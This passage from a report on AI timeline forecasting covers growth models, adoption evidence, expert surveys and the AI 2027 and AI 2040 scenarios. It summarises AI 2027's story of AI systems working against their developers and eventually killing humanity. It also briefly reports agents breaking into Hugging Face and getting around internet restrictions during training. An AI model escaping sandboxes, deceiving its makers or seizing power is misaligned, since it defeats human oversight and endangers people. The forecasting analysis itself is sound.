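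Weak links may also cause harmful milestones to arrive before beneficial ones. Jones points out that the large benefits come only once machines can do nearly every task, while breaking a single link can do great harm immediately. For example, AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it made people much richer.

### From full automation to 30% growth

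Once machines can do every task, people are no longer a weak link, and the whole economy can grow just by accumulating machines, as Binder's automated factories do. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect growth to rise towards the rate at which computing hardware has accumulated, which they put at 20% to 30% a year.

Even so, explosive growth might not arrive at the same time as full automation. With people out of the equation, output is Y = BK, where B is what a unit of capital produces in a year, and

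growth = s × B − δ + b,

where s is the share of output invested, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and b is the rate at which B improves. Suppose B starts at 0.4 and δ is 5%, in line with Jones and Tonetti's starting values. If the economy invests 20% of its output and machines improve by 4% a year, growth starts at 7%. It rises as B does, but takes decades to reach 30%.

| Share of output invested | Machines improve 4% a year | Machines improve 10% a year |
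|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 years to reach 30% growth | 11 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 2 years |

This simple calculation leaves out any speed-up in research, and by the time of full automation a unit of capital would probably produce more than it does now. Both would shorten the wait. Binder's input-output tables also imply faster growth, mainly because his economy reinvests everything. But the table shows that growth depends heavily on how much of their income owners reinvest. Bayesian Investor's forecast leaves at most ten years between capable robots and 30% growth. Reaching that growth rate so soon would be hard at today's rate of investment unless machines improved very quickly.

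### The case for slow adoption

All these models assume that firms use AI soon after it becomes worthwhile. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this assumption makes the forecasts wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's use of those products. Better methods can appear every few months, but developers have to find out what works in practice, and organisations have to change how they divide work, check results and assign responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity, and to take longest where mistakes are dangerous.

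They also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Estimates based on present uses of AI are also modest. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who expect it to add 0.7 points a year.

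The main reply is that firms might need to adjust less to more capable AI. An AI that can do a remote worker's whole job could read a company's documents, connect its software and learn its procedures, much as a new employee does, whereas electric motors couldn't help redesign the factory. New firms could also start with AI rather than convert old departments. Growiec and Prettner add that competition would push other firms to follow, since a firm that insisted on human decisions would be slower and more expensive than its rivals. They accept that productivity may stagnate or even fall at first while firms reorganise.

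This reply is convincing for software companies but much less so for hospitals, where competition doesn't shorten clinical trials or change who is liable for a mistake. It also applies only to AI that can take over whole jobs. Current systems mostly help with parts of jobs, so slow adoption today is weak evidence about how firms would respond to much more capable AI.

### What firms and programmers are doing

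Recent figures on American firms partly support both sides. In figures available by August 2026, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a steady rate. If AI follows that pattern, half of firms will use it about three and a half years after the latest figure, and 90% after about nine years. That would be faster than electrification but slower than a three-year takeoff.

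These dates are extrapolated from only two readings a few points apart, so a small survey error could move them by years. The survey question also records whether a firm uses AI, not how much work the AI does. A shop that occasionally writes an advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as a company that has automated its whole accounts department. An economic model needs the share of work done by AI, which could be rising much faster or slower than the share of firms that use it.

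Programmers are further along in adopting AI, so programming may be a better guide to what follows adoption. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding increase in downloads (reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026). Weak links would produce this pattern, since someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade people to use it.

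Working backwards from the example above gives an estimate of how tight these limits are. Suppose coding rose by the full 180% and the other work behind a release didn't change. If σ is 0.5, a 30% rise in releases implies that coding was about 36% of the work, and even unlimited code would raise releases by at most 56%. If σ is 0.3, coding was about half the work and the maximum is 35%, so programmers would already have nearly all the benefit that faster coding can bring.

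The calculation may be too pessimistic. Some projects take a long time to reach users, and programmers may be using AI to improve existing software instead of releasing more of it. Coding activity is also an imperfect measure of useful work. More importantly, AI systems can already test code and are getting better at reviewing it. If they take over those steps, releases should start to catch up with coding. Downloads could still lag, because they depend on how much new software people want and have time to try.

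## What expert surveys and forecasting platforms give

Surveys collect the judgement of many more people than growth models, which depend on a few economists' assumptions about tasks, robots and investment, but they usually record little of the reasoning behind it. The research organisation AI Impacts has run the largest series. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those invited. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions matched those of earlier rounds, so changes in opinion can be tracked.

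### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked two questions about human-level AI. The first was when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second was when they would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. For both, AI Impacts asked respondents to consider what would be feasible, regardless of adoption, and to ignore roles such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

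The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50%. The 2016 forecast for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put that milestone 122 years away. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
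|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The chance of automating every occupation by 2047 should therefore be at least as high as the 50% chance given for automating every task by then. Yet the 2023 forecast for occupations was only 10% by 2037 and didn't reach 50% until 2116. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi called this the weirdest part of the exercise. Taken literally, the forecasts mean that AI would do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations before it could do the last human job.

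*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives several possible explanations for the difference between the task and occupation forecasts, but no conclusion about which is right. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought that occupations involve physical work and tasks don't, or may have given the date when firms would actually replace people, despite the instructions. Those asked about occupations had also just estimated dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation.

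The jobs the AI researchers named count somewhat against the explanation about physical work. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, followed by the sciences and then healthcare. The researchers may have overrated the difficulty of their own profession, but they don't seem to have been thinking mainly of physical jobs.

Whatever the cause, the 69-year gap is better read as evidence of a framing effect (a change in people's answers caused by the wording or order of the questions) than as a forecast of the time between the two events.

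People may still really expect a long wait for the last few tasks. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks that people are paid for, and expected 60% within ten years. The median forecasts for 90% and 99% were 25 and 50 years away, around 2043 and 2068. Respondents therefore expected the rise from 90% to 99% to take about as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%, which fits the economists' argument about weak links. These questions differed in how much automation they specified, so the difference between the answers is easier to interpret.

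### Seventeen years from one change of wording

AI Impacts tested another framing effect by asking half the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. It gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability by each date. In 2023 the first group's answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 17 years, while the second group's answers put the same chance at 34 years. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate answers, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

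Statistical choices also affect the forecasts. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines alternatives and combines the questions about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A simple average of the two published forecasts would give at least 30% by 2047, since the forecast is 50% for tasks and at least 10% for occupations. Much of the difference presumably comes from how Adamczewski fitted and combined the answers.

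The trend in answers about tasks is more informative than any single date, because answers to the same question moved earlier in every round. The date for occupations moved later between 2016 and 2022 and has moved earlier since. But AI Impacts' latest answers are already old, because they predate Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5, the model that Dean Ball thought met OpenAI's definition of AGI. The response rate was only 10%, and Portfolio reports that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these conferences than they used to.

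### After human-level AI

AI Impacts has also asked a few questions about what would happen within a given number of years after human-level AI, which surveys rarely ask. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after machines could do every task, and a 60% chance after thirty years. The corresponding answers for explosive technological progress were 20% and 80%.

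A rough median wait can be worked out from each pair of answers by assuming that the wait follows a lognormal distribution. For explosive progress, the two probabilities are equally far from 50%, so the median is

√(2 × 30) ≈ 8 years.

For vastly superhuman AI, the same kind of curve gives about 19 years, with roughly a 15% chance of less than three. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of an automated coder. His forecast starts from an easier milestone, so he expects AI to make more progress in much less time.

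The survey answers also suggest that technology would start advancing explosively about a decade before AI became vastly superhuman. That order is possible if huge numbers of human-level systems are enough to transform research, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue. But the answers are weak evidence for it, because each question went to only about 300 people and the curve between the two points is an assumption.

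Respondents also judged the argument that feedback from AI research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median answer was that it had "about an even chance" of being broadly correct. Most of these answers have hardly changed since 2016, even though the forecast date of human-level AI became 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023. Researchers may think the speed of progress after human-level AI doesn't depend on when it arrives. They may also be giving round numbers in answer to questions they have rarely considered.

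The survey's 2023 respondents also forecast milestones for particular technologies. They put AI that can install the wiring in a new house 17 years away, AI that can prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals 22 years away, and AI that can solve a famous open problem in mathematics 27 years away. The last forecast is slightly later than the one for machines that can do every task better than people. The two forecasts are consistent, since people haven't solved most of these problems either, but the order shows that some researchers expect hard discoveries to take time even after AI surpasses people.

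AI Impacts also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In 2023 the mean answer was 16.2% when the question set no time limit and 14.4% when it specified the next hundred years. Either respondents thought nearly all the risk fell within those hundred years, or they paid little attention to the limit.

### A panel with repeated questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a three-year project that surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and 1,400 members of the public, usually every month. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry.

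Many of the questions are about measurable quantities in a given year. The table gives some of the experts' forecasts from the first year, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) and Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* report them.

| Quantity | Starting level | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% | no figure |
| American ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles | 0.27% | 20% | no figure |
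| Papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI | 3% | 30% | no figure |
| AI's share of American electricity use | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| Adults using AI companions | no figure | 15% | 30% |

The experts also expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030. Most of these forecasts are about how widely AI will spread, and people will be able to check them fairly soon. They are little help in predicting medical progress, since a paper can use AI without leading to a treatment.

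The electricity forecasts suggest that the typical expert doesn't expect an industrial explosion in the 2030s. AI's share of electricity would rise sevenfold by 2030, then less than double over the next ten years. This is weak evidence, because a share can stay level while the total grows. Binder calculates that automated factories could double the power supply by 2040, and a forecast of AI's share might not reveal that growth.

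The panel's experts disagree widely. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave an 81% likelihood that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward. A median doesn't show this disagreement, which may matter more than the median to someone planning for the future.

### When will the panel agree that AGI exists?

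In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups' median answer was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

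The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the last two rows, so the experts' unconditional median is around 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers as though one person had given them all.

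Also, panelists are forecasting when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so a panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to accept the evidence should give a later date than they would for AGI itself. Cotra and Ball's dispute over Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that the delay between AGI and agreement could be long.

In another question from the same round, panelists forecast where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance of level 8, 24% of level 9 and 11% of level 10. They therefore gave about a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's, a threshold close to Karnofsky's original idea of transformative AI.

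This is higher than the roughly 20% chance they gave AGI by about the same date. Some experts may think AI short of AGI could transform the world. The difference could also come from the calculation, since a few very high answers raise an average but not a median. Either way, the answers are not evidence that the experts expect large effects only after AGI.

Later that spring, the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Superforecasters gave 70%. These forecasts aren't conditional on AGI arriving, so they don't show how much AGI would add to the risk.

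### A forecast of other people's answers

Asking panelists to predict the panel's answers caused a more serious problem in an earlier round. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would outperform people at software engineering and make major medical advances on its own. The institute then asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Aigazine reports the predicted share of panelists choosing rapid progress as "23% odds" of that scenario.

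The question asked panelists what share of the panel would choose rapid progress, not how likely rapid progress was. Suppose one panelist was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, while another thought there was a 23% chance that everyone would and a 77% chance that nobody would. Both would answer 23%, but the first might think rapid progress was very unlikely. The physicist Titotal published an explanation of the error, and the institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

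Another objection, raised in the Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...*, was that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so anyone who expected much less progress had no suitable option. Panelists given three choices may treat the middle one as moderate even when all three are extreme.

### One name, many dates

Forecasting platforms let far more people contribute, and participants can revise their answers at any time. In late July 2026, the median date on Metaculus, the best-known platform, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. The second question requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so the four years between the dates include time for progress in robotics.

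The 2032 date is 18 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional median. Part of this difference comes from who is forecasting, since Metaculus attracts volunteers who follow AI closely. The definitions of AGI also differ. The institute's definition does not require a robot, but it does require AI to outperform strong professionals in every office job at a limited cost.

Some researchers think AGI already exists under an even looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey by the publication Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of 103 researchers, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence existed, but 26.2% believed AI could already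 improve itself with little human help.

The sample is small and may not be typical, so these percentages aren't a reliable guide to opinion in the field. But respondents gave separate answers for three milestones, and the answers differ in a sensible direction, since someone who thinks AGI exists today can still expect superintelligence to be far away.

### Asking for the gap

Subtracting one median from another is even less reliable when the medians combine many people's answers. Suppose three researchers each gave dates for human-level AI and for a cure for ageing.

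| Researcher | Human-level AI | Cure for ageing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2032 | 2 years |
| B | 2040 | 2070 | 30 years |
| C | 2060 | 2062 | 2 years |
| Median | 2040 | 2062 | 2 years |

The median dates are 22 years apart, but the median gap is two years. The first median date comes from B and the second from C, and nobody in the group expects a gap of 22 years. A survey organiser who had kept everyone's answers could calculate the median gap, but a reader couldn't work it out from the published medians alone. Even the organisers of AI Impacts' 2016 survey couldn't have calculated it for tasks and occupations, because they put those questions to different people.

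It is better to ask forecasters how long after transformative AI a milestone will come. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a forecast of this kind. It defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 50% chance of reaching it by 2034. It defines the "diffusion gap" as the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. It gives no figure for 75%, arguing that other changes would by then have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

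Adding these two medians gives 2044, but if the two waits were independent, the median for widespread use would be roughly 2050. The waits probably aren't independent, since AI that arrived later might be cheaper or easier to install. To measure this dependence, researchers would have to ask respondents for the gap at least twice, once supposing that AGI arrived early and once supposing that it arrived late.

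### How soon can anyone check?

The short-term forecasts already give some reason to suspect that the typical expert underestimates the pace of AI progress. In the survey round that began in April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR's record was then 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, with more than seven months of the year left.

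The experts predicted that the eight-hour mark would be reached in 2030, and the superforecasters predicted 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes log₂(8/3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings, or about half a year at the doubling times of 4 to 4.5 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland use. The experts must therefore have either expected a sharp slowdown or not looked closely at the trend.

Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on software tasks could still be right that hospitals, factories and regulators will change slowly, so their later dates aren't necessarily too late by the same proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 forecasts made in 2022 that could be checked by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, so the results give little help in choosing between them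 on questions about 2050.

Forecasts dated from the arrival of AGI take the longest to test. If someone predicts that most cancers will be curable within ten years of AGI, nobody can score the prediction until ten years after AGI arrives, and only if people agree on when it arrived. If AGI never arrives, nobody can ever score it. Organisers could get some evidence sooner by asking about intermediate steps, such as how many patients a cancer trial needs or how long regulators take to approve a drug. They could then check whether the people who expect fast cures answer those questions correctly.

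## Two scenarios of society after advanced AI: AI 2027 and AI 2040

A scenario is a single dated story in which each event affects what people do next. For example, a leak from a laboratory can lead to a political backlash that changes the date of a later AI system. A scenario also has to describe what companies, governments and voters do between milestones such as superintelligence and the end of most jobs, whereas a survey respondent can just give a year for each.

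The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also developed the AI Futures Model. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese rival that stays a few months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and discarded many drafts before reaching one they found plausible.

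The turning point comes in October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The public is furious, and the government sets up a joint committee to oversee OpenBrain. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

### After superintelligence in AI 2027

In the race ending of AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after AI that can replace the best programmers. By mid-2028 anyone can use the superintelligence. The United States and China create special economic zones where companies can build factories without the usual permits, and AI directs the human workers through phones and glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers appear in 2029, as do better defences against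 nuclear missiles.

The two countries then end their arms race by handing power to a jointly designed AI, but the AI systems that designed it have made it serve their own goals. Cures for most diseases exist by late 2029. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and by 2035 its robots have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the Sun.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains systems whose reasoning people can read. This delays superintelligence by only four months, to April 2028, because OpenBrain can't wait longer with the Chinese company so close behind. In May, robots match human dexterity for most movements, and in July the US and China agree to a treaty. Fusion power and cures for many diseases follow in 2029, and people start to settle the solar system around 2030.

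### How the authors chose the gaps

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long people alone would take to reach each step up to superintelligence, then shortened those times to account for AI's help. They based their robot forecast on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks, and assumed that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times as fast. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. They expect the robot economy to double in about a year at first, much as Davidson and Hadshar do.

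Even so, their robots arrive earlier than in Binder's model. Twelve months after superintelligence, production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, while Binder's model takes about four years from full automation to reach a total of 20 million.

The scenario's appendices give no similar reasoning for medicine or space, and those dates look the least secure. Amodei allows five to ten years for comparable cures, but in the race ending they take two. Even in the fastest case calculated earlier, where discovery is ten times as fast and each drug takes 1.4 years from start to finish, patients would receive only 1.4 + 10 × 0.6 = 7.4 years' worth of ordinary medical progress in the first two years. Curing most diseases by then would require a far larger speed-up, or almost no trials. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe drug approval in mid-2028 as still painfully slow.

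The space milestone has a similar problem. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a five-year construction cycle. At that rate, growing from one square kilometre of solar collectors to a trillion tonnes of them would take about 15 years. The scenario allows about five years, so each cycle would have to take less than two.

### Grading the first year

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If everything continued at that rate, superintelligence would arrive about 49 months after AI 2027's publication instead of 32, around May 2029 rather than December 2027.

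Replying to a review on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors wrote that AI companies' revenue was further ahead of the scenario than it had been when the group did its grading.

None of this is much evidence about robot factories or cures. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their predictions for 2025 and 2026 mainly on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, and later on factories and treaties. Nobody can grade those later predictions yet. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also points out that people can agree about future test scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because some think the scores are a poor guide to real ability.

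The most relevant early prediction was about how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project admits that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high, and that the speed-up only reached about that level by late 2025. Whether the AI systems share their makers' goals is also important to the story, but a reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* argued that nobody can grade a claim that a system does so until something goes wrong.

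### AI 2040: a decade bought by treaty

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is subtitled *Plan A* because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains how two countries that don't trust each other could make such a deal:

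1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design or make them, and all are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two.
2. They find the existing chips, using sales records and the enormous power demand of large data centres. The authors estimate that this would locate 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

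AI 2040 calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, which gives the plan a deadline. The plan's time is also limited because arms treaties tend to collapse and because better chips and algorithms may eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous system.

The plan may bring that last deadline closer because it requires companies to publish their research methods. Outsiders can then check whether a company is taking risks, but anyone with hidden chips also gets the methods.

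A broken deal could be worse than no deal. In an interview for 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo explained that the world would keep adding chips during the pause. If racing resumed, companies might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as before, and the later steps would go by even faster. Plan A therefore requires that, if the deal collapses, countries destroy the data centres built since it began.

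Under the plan, both countries jointly raise the limit on AI capability from the early 2030s, then stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Billions of copies of these systems work on medicine, the economy and making AI trustworthy. Around 2040, once people are confident that AI is trustworthy, they give it the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons but keep control of ordinary policy.

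Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Alexander says this date is only for the sake of the story. He thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems advise it. *AI 2040* therefore doesn't forecast superintelligence in 2040 even if governments adopt the plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar coalition, with limits on the size of training runs. It sets no end date for the limits, which would remain until AI development could proceed safely.

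### A slowdown with 85% growth

Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy in this slower world grows about 85% a year by 2032–33, under an agreed limit of one doubling a year. Countries enforce the limit by capping computing power and trading permits to use it. Alexander argues that the limit is needed to keep countries in the deal. If, for example, America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow about ninefold within ten years, giving China a strong reason to leave.

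In Plan A, the world economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, an average of 70% a year, according to a footnote quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement. In the "extreme change" scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, GDP is only 32% higher by 2030. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, growth approaches 10% by 2040. So Plan A slows AI down but still assumes that weak links in the economy hardly limit growth.

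Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and everyone lives on a citizens' dividend. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, but output could at most quadruple in that time under the growth limit. Either the dividend's share of output would have to grow 16-fold, or the price adjustment accounts for most of the increase, so the dollar figures are a poor guide to how much richer people would be.

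### The same milestones under different policies

| Milestone | AI 2027, race | AI 2027, slowdown | AI 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches top human experts | late 2027 | by February 2028 | mid-2030s |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2040 |
| US–China agreement | 2029 | July 2028 | late 2020s |
| Extremely fast economic growth | 2028 | 2028 | by 2032–33 |
| Basic income or dividend | by late 2029 | by 2029 | 2033 |
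| Few people still do necessary work | late 2029 | early 2030s | by 2036–37 |
| Major cures | most diseases by late 2029 | many diseases in 2029 | cancer by 2035 |
| Expansion into space | 2030 | about 2030 | after 2040 |

Superintelligence arrives 12 years later in AI 2040 than in the race ending of AI 2027. Policy accounts for ten of those years, and the other two come from a revised forecast of when superintelligence would arrive without a deal. The cures arrive only about six years later, and if the same two-year revision applies to them, policy accounts for about four of those years.

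Cures come two years after superintelligence in AI 2027's race ending and five years before it in AI 2040. The timing differs because Plan A holds back the most dangerous systems but lets slightly weaker ones do medical research. Policy can therefore change the order of milestones as well as their dates, and a forecaster who counts years from superintelligence and ignores policy could get that order wrong.

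The comparison is biased because in Plan A the United States makes only good decisions. A real slowdown might come with worse regulation, which could delay the cures by as much as the slowdown delays superintelligence.

### Why a convincing story can be unlikely

Suppose a story contains ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. But readers tend to rate a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, because details make events easier to imagine. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

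In his AXRP interview, Lifland accepted that vague claims are more likely to be true, but said that working through a specific course of events is valuable even if it is unlikely. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that writing out what an AI might do, instead of assuming it would find a way to win, taught them a lot about the strategic situation. These are good reasons to write scenarios, but they don't make the dates more reliable. Readers can also easily take the year in the title as the forecast, although Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

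Telling the story as a single path also obscures how uncertain its writers are. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the progress they describe in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so that year's events might take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years, and every later date would move too. They say this in an appendix that many readers will never see. They also explored other branches and invited critics to write their own.

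Other groups publish several scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations offers five, including one in which AI stops improving much. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes severe economic disruption and a takeoff with dangerous AI. Readers are less likely to mistake any of these scenarios for the forecast, but without a probability for each, they still can't tell which to prepare for most.

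*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critical response to AI 2027, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary will have happened. The second prediction already looks doubtful, since OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Plan A has drawn different objections. One reader of the announcement thought politicians would not connect AI with China in the way the plan needs, and might take over the AI companies instead. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted more about what happens if AI's self-improvement stalls, in which case the plan might delay useful inventions for little benefit. Alexander concedes that he is wrong about everything if AI brings only modest inventions in the 2040s. He tells people who want faster growth that Plan A would still bring more growth than they expect.

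### Has anyone slowed down?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate, so the range isn't very firm. A one-in-ten chance of a ten-year delay would barely move the median date for superintelligence, but it could greatly delay the date by which superintelligence is 95% likely.

AI companies paused some work in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The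 Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses are good evidence that companies will stop after a specific failure, even when it costs them money. They are much weaker evidence for a long delay, because each company acted alone and the pauses that have ended lasted weeks. That is closer to the four months in AI 2027's slowdown ending than to the ten years in Plan A.

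Support for something longer is growing, but governments have done little to require it. Amodei called in September for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, takes Plan A's central claim to be that governing AI requires a treaty on computing power, not voluntary promises, which would make the accord the wrong kind of measure.

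Talks between the two governments are a little more encouraging. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. Under Plan A, a president wouldn't need to choose a deal until 2028 or 2029, so the lack of a treaty now is not strong evidence against it. But the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop, so governments that want the option of a verified slowdown by then would need to start funding it soon.

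## How earlier forecasts of many technologies turned out

Nobody can yet check the later dates in scenarios such as AI 2027. But people have published long lists of technologies with predicted dates since at least the 1960s, and most of the dates on the oldest lists have passed. In one of the first, RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked experts to predict when more than a hundred developments would happen, from better contraceptives to a military force on the Moon.

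### The Delphi method

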